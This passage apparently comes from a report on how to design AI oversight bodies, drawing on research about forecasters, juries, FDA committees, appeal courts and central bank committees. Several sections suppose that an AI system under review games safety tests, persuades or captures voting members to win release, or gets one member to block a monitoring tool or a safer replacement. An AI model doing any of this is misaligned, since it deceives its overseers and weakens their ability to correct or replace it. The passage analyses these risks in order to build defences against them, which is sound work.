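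None of this shows that ability matters more than cognitive diversity, because the Good Judgment Project did not test whether elite teams did better when their members thought differently from one another. It chose five top performers from each experimental condition, so the elite forecasters had at least learned to forecast in different ways. It could also choose from more than 2,000 people whose records it had scored on the same questions. An appointments panel with 20 candidates and no such scores will find it much harder to identify the best.

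### A few good judges instead of the whole crowd

An organisation with several forecasts to choose from can follow the best forecaster, average all the forecasts, or average those of a few of the best forecasters. Following the best forecaster is risky. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of about 50 economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

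*The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) examined the third option with simulations and 90 sets of past judgements. It recommends ranking people on past accuracy and averaging the judgements of the top five. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) reports that accuracy in the 2014 study peaked with about five to 13 judges.

Mannes and colleagues estimated the size of the benefit in an earlier draft, using forecasts of six US economic indicators. Compared with the typical economist, the most recent best performer had a 15% smaller error, the average of the whole panel had a 21% smaller error, and averages of two to ten recent top performers had a 26% smaller error.

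A small number of judges is enough because the gains from averaging shrink quickly. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, averaging n equally accurate judges achieves 1 − 1/n of the reduction in squared error that an unlimited number would bring, however correlated their errors are. Three judges achieve 67% of it, five 80% and ten 90%. A sixth equally accurate judge adds only about three percentage points, so a slightly less accurate one can easily make the average worse.

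Correlated errors limit that reduction, so it also helps to measure what each person adds to the group. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Budescu and Chen, calculated how much a crowd's accuracy changed when each person was left out. When 1,233 judges forecast almost 200 current events, weighting people by this contribution worked better than weighting them by their own accuracy. The method worked by finding people who consistently did better than the crowd, so individual ability still mattered.

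Olsson and Loveday tested several ways of selecting forecasters, using US and European surveys of professional forecasters. Choosing people by their accuracy over the previous four quarters kept two or three people and gave a squared error 16% lower than the whole panel's. A search that started with everyone and repeatedly dropped the person whose removal helped most kept about ten people on average and gave an error 26% lower than the panel's. When the search instead started with the best forecaster and added others, it usually stopped at one or two people, and the error was only 14% lower. Group size may therefore explain much of the difference between the methods.

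They also found that old records can mislead. Ranking forecasters on their whole history gave no improvement over the full panel, although the financial crisis fell within the period and may have changed which of them did well.

A body that chooses members for their different views has to accept that they will disagree. In an experiment in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, people who saw only consultants' expertise preferred groups with varied backgrounds, while people who saw only the consultants' predictions put more trust in groups that agreed. An executive could easily appoint a varied oversight body and then lose confidence in it because its members' risk estimates differ.

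### Four months of argument about catastrophe

Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within months. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, also asked about threats to humanity as far ahead as 2100. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

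The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-term danger from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when there is little risk that events will soon prove them wrong. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

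This result suggests that an oversight body shouldn't rely on discussion to produce agreement about long-term risks. Members may still disagree widely at the deadline, so the body needs to decide in advance how to combine their estimates. The result doesn't show that such people would resist a persuasive AI, because the arguments came from other participants who were trying to be accurate.

By September 2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities the groups had given to the actual outcomes.

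| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad has a Brier score of 1.91, close to the worst possible score of 2. The specialists' 8.6% scores 1.67. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5, far better than either.

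The four outcomes are weak evidence that a body overseeing AI should prefer AI specialists to good general forecasters. They all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, so they amount to much less than four separate tests. Specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and they were less accurate there. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists may expect more from technology in their own field, which helped them when progress was fast.

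The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. An oversight body could calculate both rules' forecasts as a check on its members' estimates. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it can't show whose view of those risks to trust.

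### What human forecasters still add

AI systems can now make forecasts too. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

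Individual professionals still had some advantage over the bots in the summer, but it had shrunk. Nine professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer. Bots also do best in small, select teams. In the spring, Metaculus found that teams of the best two to ten bots performed similarly and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of the best ten bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points.

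Another comparison, ForecastBench, produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, AI systems may owe part of their accuracy to the traders who set the price.

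These results weaken the case for giving someone a seat on an oversight body only because they forecast well, since a few good bots can provide estimates of similar quality on short-term questions. Human forecasts may still improve a combined estimate. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The two teams evidently made different mistakes, and averaging helps most in that situation. However, a contest between the teams doesn't test how well a mixed team would forecast.

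People also have to decide which questions to ask. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises ForecastBench's questions and argues that forecasts risk becoming a parlour game unless decision makers supply the topics. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it stands to gain from this argument, but the point applies to oversight. A bot can estimate the chance of a serious cyberattack, but members still have to define "serious" and decide how likely an attack must be to justify a delay.

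Human forecasters can also be more independent of the company under review than many bots. In spring, the highest-ranked of Metaculus's own bots ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. If a body overseeing one of these companies used a bot built on that company's model, the company would in effect supply the forecaster. A bot built on a rival's model would avoid that problem but might still make the same errors, as Kohli's nine judges often did with one another.

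### Misleading evidence and slow answers

Forecasters in these tournaments had to cope with secretive governments and unreliable news, but nobody designed the evidence to mislead them. A developer or an AI system seeking approval could design evidence to mislead an oversight body. The system might behave well on the tests that members use for their estimates, or either might explain away each warning sign. Someone who updates quickly on new evidence, which is a strength in a tournament, could then be easier to mislead. A good Brier score therefore shows that a candidate can weigh ordinary evidence, but not that they can spot evidence designed to mislead them.

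Oversight questions also take longer to resolve, and some never do. If a body delays a model because its members see a 30% chance of serious harm after release, nobody will find out whether releasing it then would have caused that harm. The body can still score members on related questions that resolve sooner, such as whether outside testers will find a way around a safeguard within three months. But the persuasion tournament gives little reason to assume that members who forecast these questions accurately will also be accurate about long-term risks.

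Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to score. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% on each of many separate questions. A member who always says 1% will have an average Brier score of about 0.0198, while one who always says zero will average 0.0200. It would take about 1,600 such questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, and by then about 16 catastrophes would have happened.

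## Juries: size, unanimity and mixed membership

Jurors spend days listening to people whose job is to persuade them, whereas nobody in a forecasting tournament sets out to mislead the forecasters. Researchers have studied juries for longer than any other small body that faces this kind of persuasion. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999. About two thirds used mock juries, which deliberate after a simulated trial and whose verdicts have no consequences.

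### What protects jurors from persuaders

Courts give jurors several protections that an oversight body may lack. Each side's lawyer can answer the other's arguments and question the other's witnesses. A judge enforces rules of evidence that keep some claims away from the jury. Nobody may discuss the case with a juror in private. On an oversight body, a developer may brief members privately, an AI system may talk to a liaison team for hours, and often nobody has the job of arguing the other side.

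Under these protections, lawyers' personal style seems to make little difference. In one experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, a lawyer's annoying behaviour initially turned mock jurors against that side, but most of this bias disappeared after they deliberated. In interviews, however, real jurors said that opening statements gave them a framework for understanding the evidence. A developer or an AI system that writes the first summary of its own test results would have the same opportunity to shape how overseers understand them.

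Keeping information from jurors works better than asking them to ignore it. Devine and colleagues conclude that instructions to ignore information generally fail and sometimes backfire. Juries still took account of pretrial publicity and a defendant's criminal record. A chair therefore can't expect members to set aside an AI system's one-sided case once they have heard it, so the body needs to decide in advance who will hear it.

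Extra jurors give little protection against a witness who lies convincingly, because a lie that fools one juror is likely to fool the others. The main protection is the opposing lawyer's chance to expose the lie. Researchers try to reproduce this protection in experiments where two AI systems debate before a judge.

### Why the Supreme Court accepted six jurors but not five

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed six-person juries in criminal trials, calling the traditional 12 a historical accident. The Court said a jury had to be large enough to deliberate, resist intimidation and have a fair chance of representing the community, and it saw little reason to think six jurors would do this less well than 12.

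Eight years later, the Court rejected juries of five in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978). A five-person jury in Atlanta had taken 38 minutes to convict a cinema manager of showing an obscene film. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion drew on research that *Williams* had prompted, including a calculation about minority views. If 10% of people hold a view, the probability that a randomly picked jury of n people includes none of them is 0.9ⁿ. The table extends the calculation to other sizes.

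| Members | At least one holder | At least two holders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 22.5% |
| 12 | 71.8% | 34.1% |

This arithmetic doesn't justify drawing the line between five and six. Going from 12 jurors to six lowers the chance of including a minority view by 25 percentage points, a drop the Court accepted. Going from six to five lowers it by only another six points. Most of the research in Blackmun's opinion compared juries of six and 12, and *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency* points out that no study had compared five with six. Justice Lewis Powell conceded that the distinction was difficult to justify but wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere".

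The two opinions also differ on what makes a minority effective. In *Williams*, the Court suggested that the minority's share of the jury matters, so two jurors out of six would be as effective as four out of 12. Blackmun stressed the value of having at least one ally. Asch's experiments on conformity, in which a single ally greatly reduced people's errors, support Blackmun. One dissenter among six is therefore probably in a weaker position than two among 12.

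Small groups can also give a rare view too much weight. If 10% of people hold a view, the chance that they fill at least a third of the seats is 11.4% on a jury of six and 2.6% on a jury of 12.

An oversight body doesn't have to pick its members at random. If an appointments panel already knows that a minority view matters, such as doubt about a standard safety test, it can give that view two seats even on a body of five. The calculation matters more for views that nobody thought to look for, which small bodies will often lack.

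### What larger juries do differently

*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies comparing juries of six and 12, with 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors in total. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups. They deliberated longer, more often failed to reach a verdict, and may have remembered testimony more accurately. According to Devine and colleagues, the average difference in deliberation time was 20 minutes across all the studies and 44 minutes in three studies of real juries. Members of smaller juries took part more, and more equally.

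Saks and Marti did not find that larger juries were more likely to reach the correct verdict. However, they counted a verdict as correct if most people in the population would have favoured it, which is a poor substitute for knowing whether the defendant was guilty. Blackmun cited two earlier mock-jury experiments by Saks in which larger juries did better. Student juries of 12 reached the correct verdict 83% of the time, and student juries of six 69% of the time. For juries of former jurors, the figures were 71% and 57%.

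Easy cases can hide an effect of jury size. In a Michigan experiment, 16 juries watched the same trial about a car accident, and none found for the plaintiff, so the experiment could not have detected any difference between large and small juries. Blackmun's opinion includes an estimate that juries of different sizes could disagree in at most 14% of cases. Many of the decisions that reach an oversight body may be close, and size matters more in close cases.

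Smaller juries also seem less consistent. In civil trials in Michigan, the standard deviation of damages was $58,335 for juries of six and $24,834 for juries of twelve. The two sets of juries heard different cases, which could explain part of the gap, but chance alone should make smaller groups more variable.

Blackmun also cited a statistical model by Nagel and Neef that put the best jury size between six and eight. This range depends on their assumption that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. An oversight body has to make a similar judgement about the relative harm of releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one.

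### Unanimous and majority verdicts

In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a re-enacted murder trial to 69 mock juries of 12. Some juries had to be unanimous, while others needed only ten or eight votes. The juries that didn't have to be unanimous reached verdicts faster, and members of small factions had less say in them.

Devine and colleagues report similar results from other experiments. Juries that did not need unanimity took fewer polls, deadlocked less often, and tended to stop deliberating once they had enough votes. Jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict were more confident in it. The effects were small and probably appear mainly when the evidence is neither very weak nor very strong. On a five-member oversight body that decides by simple majority, three members could likewise end a discussion before answering the other two.

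In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. *Juries in flux* (Parisi and Singh, 2025) traces Louisiana's rule allowing non-unanimous convictions to 1898, when, according to some historians, its supporters feared that jurors from ethnic minorities would veto convictions. *Ramos* interprets the US Constitution, so it isn't evidence that unanimous juries are more accurate. An earlier decision, *Burch v. Louisiana* (1979), let states use smaller juries or drop unanimity, but not both for the same jury. An oversight body of five that decides by three votes to two lacks both the range of views of a large jury and the protection of a unanimity rule.

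### How unanimity could convict more innocent people

If each juror votes on their own reading of the evidence, a unanimity rule makes it very hard to convict an innocent person. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that this may not hold when jurors vote strategically. Under unanimity, a juror's vote to acquit changes the outcome only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that the others saw stronger evidence of guilt, and vote to convict despite personal doubts. If several jurors reason this way, they can convict a defendant most of them privately think is innocent.

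In a simple version of the model, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror privately receives evidence that is right with probability p. Jurors want to convict if the probability of guilt is above q. Let s be the chance that a juror whose evidence points to innocence still votes to convict. When jurors mix their votes in this way, s satisfies

[(p + (1 − p)s) / (1 − p + ps)]ⁿ⁻¹ = [p/(1 − p)] × [q/(1 − q)].

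The table shows the results when p is 0.7 and q is 0.5. The last three columns give the chance of convicting an innocent defendant.

| Jurors | s | Unanimity, honest voting | Unanimity, strategic voting | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 2.7% | 14.1% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.2% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 0.77 | Under 0.01% | 20.0% | 9.9% |

With strategic voting, adding jurors makes wrongful convictions more likely under unanimity and less likely under majority rule. But the risk under unanimity depends heavily on how cautious the jurors are. If five jurors want to be 90% sure of guilt before they convict, the chance that a juror whose evidence points to innocence still votes to convict falls to 5%, and the chance of a wrongful conviction falls to 0.4%. Similarly, members of an oversight body that needs unanimity to release a model should have little reason to vote against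 their own evidence if they would approve a release only when nearly certain that it is safe.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), using groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many people did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed the other way. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's main prediction.

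The original model also leaves out discussion and hung juries, which cannot agree on a verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds both. Coughlan found general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Members of an oversight body who share their evidence before voting have less need to guess what their colleagues know. Strategic voting is therefore a weak objection to unanimity when members deliberate openly and want the same outcome.

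### Blocking a release and blocking a halt

Most criminal trials require a unanimous verdict, so one juror can block an acquittal as well as a conviction. If the jury is hung, prosecutors can usually try the case again. Parisi and Singh point out that a hung jury amounts to an acquittal if prosecutors never retry the case. An oversight body's charter similarly has to specify what happens when members cannot agree.

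Requiring a unanimous vote to release a model lets any one member block the release, while requiring a unanimous vote to stop a release lets any one member block the halt. The table shows the effects of both rules for five members who vote independently and are each right 70% of the time. The last two columns assume that an AI system argues for release and that each member follows it with probability 0.4.

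| Votes needed for release | Unsafe model released | Safe model delayed | Unsafe model released, with AI influence | Safe model delayed, with AI influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one member can block a release) | 0.2% | 83.2% | 6.6% | 62.9% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 47.2% | 30.3% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 64.7% | 4.4% |
| 1 (one member can block a halt) | 83.2% | 0.2% | 98.7% | Under 0.1% |

To be released, an AI system has to persuade all five members if any member can block a release, but only three under majority rule. Requiring unanimity to shut down a system already in use is especially dangerous, because persuading one member is enough to keep it running.

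A unanimity rule lets any member block a release, so the body would also delay most safe models. With nine members instead of five, and no AI influence, it would approve only 4% of safe models. The rule also offers little protection against an argument that convinces every member at once. If the AI has a 40% chance of persuading the whole body and otherwise persuades nobody, a five-member body would release an unsafe model 40% of the time.

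A veto can also help an AI system that benefits from delay. Suppose the body must approve a new monitoring tool or a safer replacement for the system. If any member can block approval, the system needs to persuade only one member. A charter should therefore apply the veto only to dangerous actions.

Deliberation, which the table leaves out, makes deadlock much less common. One study that Blackmun cited put the share of hung juries at about 5% for 12 members and 2.4% for six. Kalven and Zeisel, who interviewed jurors from 225 trials, found that the majority on the first ballot got its verdict more than 90% of the time. Some of the outvoted jurors will have changed their minds for good reasons, but others probably gave in. A member's veto on an oversight body may therefore cause fewer delays than the table suggests, but may also stop fewer unsafe releases.

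### When a unanimous vote is weaker evidence

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* explains why unanimous approval, usually taken as the best evidence that a decision is right, can mislead if someone may have captured the decision makers. The paper examines the Sanhedrin, the court in Jewish law that tried capital cases with 23 or 71 judges. Under a Talmudic rule, if all the judges voted to convict, the defendant went free.

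In Dewan's model, independent judges sometimes disagree, but a captured court always convicts unanimously, whether or not the defendant is guilty. One vote for acquittal therefore shows that the court is still independent. The same reasoning applies to an oversight body if a developer or a persuasive AI might win over all its members. Suppose five members are each right 70% of the time, a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and there is a 10% chance that somebody has captured the whole body.

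| Vote for release | Chance the model is safe, no risk of capture | Chance the model is safe, 10% risk of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 4–1 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 5–0 | 98.6% | 71.1% |

With a 10% risk of capture, a unanimous vote is barely more reassuring than a three-to-two vote. Even a 1.2% risk makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a four-to-one vote.

An oversight body shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule, because a developer could avoid unanimity by arranging for one ally to vote against release. Dewan's argument also assumes that independent members reach their views separately. If an AI system is obviously safe, honest members will often agree. But the argument is still a good reason to examine a unanimous approval more closely when all the members spoke to the same AI system. The Sanhedrin's most junior judges voted first, before they could defer to senior colleagues,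 and an oversight body could easily do the same.

### What mixed juries show about diversity

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), the psychologist Samuel Sommers compared six-person mock juries that were either all white or made up of four white and two Black members. Each jury considered a sexual assault case against a Black defendant. The mixed juries deliberated longer and discussed a wider range of information. Their white members also mentioned more facts and made fewer factual errors than white members of all-white juries.

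White jurors who knew they would deliberate in a mixed group were more lenient towards the defendant even before discussion began, so the difference did not come only from information or arguments from Black jurors. This suggests that people may think more carefully when they expect to discuss a case with people unlike themselves. The finding is good evidence that a group's membership can change how its existing members work, but it is not a test of cognitive diversity.

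Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson studied real felony trials in two Florida counties in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012). They used chance variation in the pool from which the court selected each jury. Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool had at least one Black member, the gap disappeared.

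The jurors were deciding real trials with serious consequences, and because the pool's membership varied by chance, it probably caused the difference. But Black members of the pool did not always end up on the jury, and their presence could have changed which other people the lawyers removed, so the study cannot isolate what a Black juror contributed to deliberations. The researchers also had no independent record of who was guilty, and equal conviction rates don't prove that the verdicts were accurate.

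Smaller juries are less likely to be mixed in this way. The National Center for State Courts describes a study of 133 trials in California in which juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of 12 to have at most one Black member.

The two experiments on mixed juries are about racial bias in judging a defendant. Devine and colleagues found that juries tend to treat defendants who resemble them more leniently. Members who have all worked at AI companies might similarly be too sympathetic to a company under review, and an outsider might make them more careful. No jury study has tested this with professional backgrounds, and none gives a reason to expect that a member of a different race with the same training would find technical flaws that the others miss.

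## Expert panels, court panels and rate-setting committees

Members of drug advisory committees, appeal courts and central banks' rate-setting committees are appointed for their expertise, and many serve together for years. This makes these bodies more like an AI oversight body than juries are, since jurors are drawn from the general public for a single case. As with juries, however, it is much easier to show that something changed members' votes than that it improved their decisions.

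### How drug advisory committees vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on its hardest decisions about new drugs. The drug company and the FDA each prepare a briefing and give a presentation. Members then ask questions, deliberate and vote on questions that the FDA has written. About 13 people vote on a typical question. Most are doctors or scientists, but patients and consumers usually each have a representative.

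The FDA's human drug advisory committees met 409 times between 2010 and 2021, according to Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. They supported 149 of the 219 new drugs they voted on. These votes don't bind the FDA, but its actions eventually matched 88% of them. It approved 97% of the drugs that committees had supported and a third of those they had opposed.

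This agreement doesn't show that the advice was good, or even that it had much influence. Daval and colleagues note that members may predict what the FDA will do anyway, or the FDA may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An oversight body that meets only when the developer invites it would have the same weakness.

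The choice of members matters most when a vote is close. In July 2026, an FDA advisory committee voted 8–6, with one abstention, to let pharmacies use two peptides in bulk compounding (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*, 2026). If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. Fidler (2026) noted in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the peptides under review lacked substantive evidence of safety and effectiveness. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting.

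The wording of a question affects how hard committee members find it. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, examined 990 explanations of votes on cancer drugs. Members described 9.3% of the votes as difficult. The figure was about 4% when the FDA simply asked whether to approve a drug, and about 15 percentage points higher when it asked whether to keep or withdraw an existing approval. An oversight body may find it harder to halt a system already in use than to judge a new one.

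### Voting in turn or all at once

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees announced and explained their votes one after another. At a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx, the first member the chair called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Members now vote at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and give their reasons afterwards. The FDA decided against secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion.

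Voting in turn can waste information even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose each member's private reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time, and the first two members vote yes. A third member who reads the evidence as favoring no has two signals for yes and one for no, so their best choice is to vote yes. The fourth member then sees three yes votes, but those votes reflect only two people's private evidence.

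*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) estimates how often this happens, using 10,466 votes from before and after the change. In its model, about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier votes. Even this small share can create a lot of false agreement. In simulations where yes and no were equally likely to be right, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. The real committees were unanimous in 48% of votes before the change and 29% after it.

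Temporary members, whom the FDA adds for a specific meeting, were more likely than regular members to be influenced by earlier votes (55% compared with 38%). A body that brings in a specialist for one release decision therefore has a particular reason not to let permanent members vote first.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Chan and Markou, offers a second explanation for the fall in unanimity. They argue that members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons have less need to question them during the discussion. They measured how widely the words ranged in meaning in transcripts of 563 meetings. Discussions became broader after the change, members directed more of their questions to each other, and quieter members spoke relatively more. The broader discussions accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. Discussions were also broader when members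 came from more professions and when they had served together before.

The evidence that decisions improved is weaker. Among drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 (8.6%) from the earlier period later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) from the later period. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the newer drugs had less time to be withdrawn. The result for serious safety warnings is stronger. Among drugs approved without such a warning, 14 of 43 from the earlier period eventually received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period, and the difference remained after Chan and Markou allowed for time on the market. Committees supported a similar share of drugs in both periods, so greater caution probably doesn't explain the difference.

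Every committee changed its voting procedure on the same day, so there was no comparison group. Membership was also changing at about that time. On the gastrointestinal drugs committee, members with a financial conflict cast about 33% of votes in 2001–2005 and 8% in 2006–2010, according to *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*. Chan and Markou adjusted for such changes, and their main results held among committees where at least three quarters of members had served in both periods. The new procedure therefore probably broadened discussion, but it is less certain that it made drugs safer.

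Speaking order may matter even when votes are simultaneous. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* reports that members of a medical device panel who spoke later were more often in the minority, under both voting procedures. This seems to contradict the idea that later voters join the majority, but the study excluded unanimous votes, including any that herding had produced.

### Financial ties to the company

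People with financial ties to a company may favour it, but a company may also hire the people who know most about its products. This makes it hard to separate the effects of money and expertise.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members. Compared with members without financial ties, those with ties only to the company under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who served on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 65% chance of supporting a drug, the chances for these two groups would be about 73% and 90%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no detectable bias.

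Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a less consistent pattern. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. After Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased.

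Neither study randomly assigned ties, and a vote for the company isn't necessarily a mistake. Together, the studies give more reason to exclude paid advisers of the company under review than to exclude everyone who has ever worked in the industry. A researcher who has worked for several AI companies may owe less to any one of them, but could still share the industry's general views.

Members who represent the public can have less visible ties to industry. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these ties changed votes, but an appointments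 panel that reserves a seat for civil society should ask who funds the candidate's organisation as well as who pays the candidate.

### One colleague from the other party

US federal appeals courts provide something close to a natural experiment on panel membership. They randomly assign judges to panels of three, so panels with different members hear similar cases under the same rules. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of each judge's politics.

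In several areas of law, including affirmative action, sex discrimination and disability, judges' votes followed party lines. The pattern was stronger when all three judges came from the same party and weaker when a judge sat with two colleagues from the other party. But in abortion and death penalty cases, judges voted along party lines regardless of their colleagues' party. A new colleague may have little effect on views that members hold very strongly.

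Cross and Tiller, in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, proposed one reason why a single colleague could matter despite being outvoted. They studied cases involving the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024. Judges who disliked the agency's policy could avoid deferring to it by declaring that the law was clear and that the agency had misread it. In one 1995 case, three Republican appointees did this when they struck down a rule promoting renewable ingredients in petrol.

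A judge from the other party can act as a whistleblower by threatening to write a dissent that shows how the majority has bent the rules. A higher court might then reverse the decision. The judge might also make the majority aware of their own bias.

Cross and Tiller tested this on cases that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, decided between 1991 and 1995. Panels with a Republican majority reached conservative results 54% of the time, while those with a Democratic majority reached liberal results 68% of the time. When following *Chevron* meant ruling against the majority's politics, panels with judges from only one party followed it 33% of the time, compared with 62% for mixed panels.

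A much larger study, *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (2018), did not find this effect. It covered more than 1,600 *Chevron* cases over 11 years and found that the doctrine strongly limited partisan voting. The same researchers report in Law & Liberty's *The Federalist Society's Chevron Deference Dilemma* that mixed panels were no more likely than uniform ones to apply the doctrine, and that agencies won about as often before either kind. Cross and Tiller had studied only about 170 cases from one court, so the larger study is better evidence about appeal courts in general.

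Legal scholars also disagree about why colleagues influence each other. Pauline Kim argued that judges respond to the political balance of the whole court, which can rehear a panel's case. In *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, Linkous and Tiller replied that this explanation neglects legal doctrine.

These studies are strong evidence that a panel's membership can change its votes, but none has an independent record of the right decisions. Cross and Tiller concede that nobody can prove that a particular opinion is insincere. The whistleblower idea is still useful for designing an oversight body because it shows what a dissenter needs. The rules must be clear enough for others to see when the majority has broken them, and the dissent must reach someone with the power to act. Federal judges also have life tenure, so they can't lose their jobs for dissenting,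 while a lone outsider whom the developer can dismiss is in a much weaker position.

### Central banks and the case for five to nine members

Most central banks set interest rates by committee. The sizes of these committees vary a great deal.

| Central bank | Votes | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss National Bank | 3 | All work full-time at the bank |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 5 | Three insiders and two outsiders |
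| Bank of England | 9 | Five insiders and four outsiders |
| US Federal Reserve | 12 | Seven governors and five regional bank presidents |
| European Central Bank | 21 | Six board members and 15 rotating votes for national governors |

Two considerations favour having five to nine members. A committee of three or four pools few separate judgements, and a strong chair needs to win over only one or two people. With more than nine, members have less time to speak and less reason to prepare, because each has less effect on the result. Anne Sibert reviewed research from economics and psychology in *Central Banking by Committee* (2006) and concluded that a rate-setting committee probably shouldn't have many more than five members.

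*Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* adds a theoretical argument against large committees, using the FDA's as an example. A single vote rarely decides the outcome in a large group, so members who care about their own record as well as the outcome may vote to protect that record. A member of a drug committee, for instance, might vote against a useful drug to avoid the risk of having supported a harmful one.

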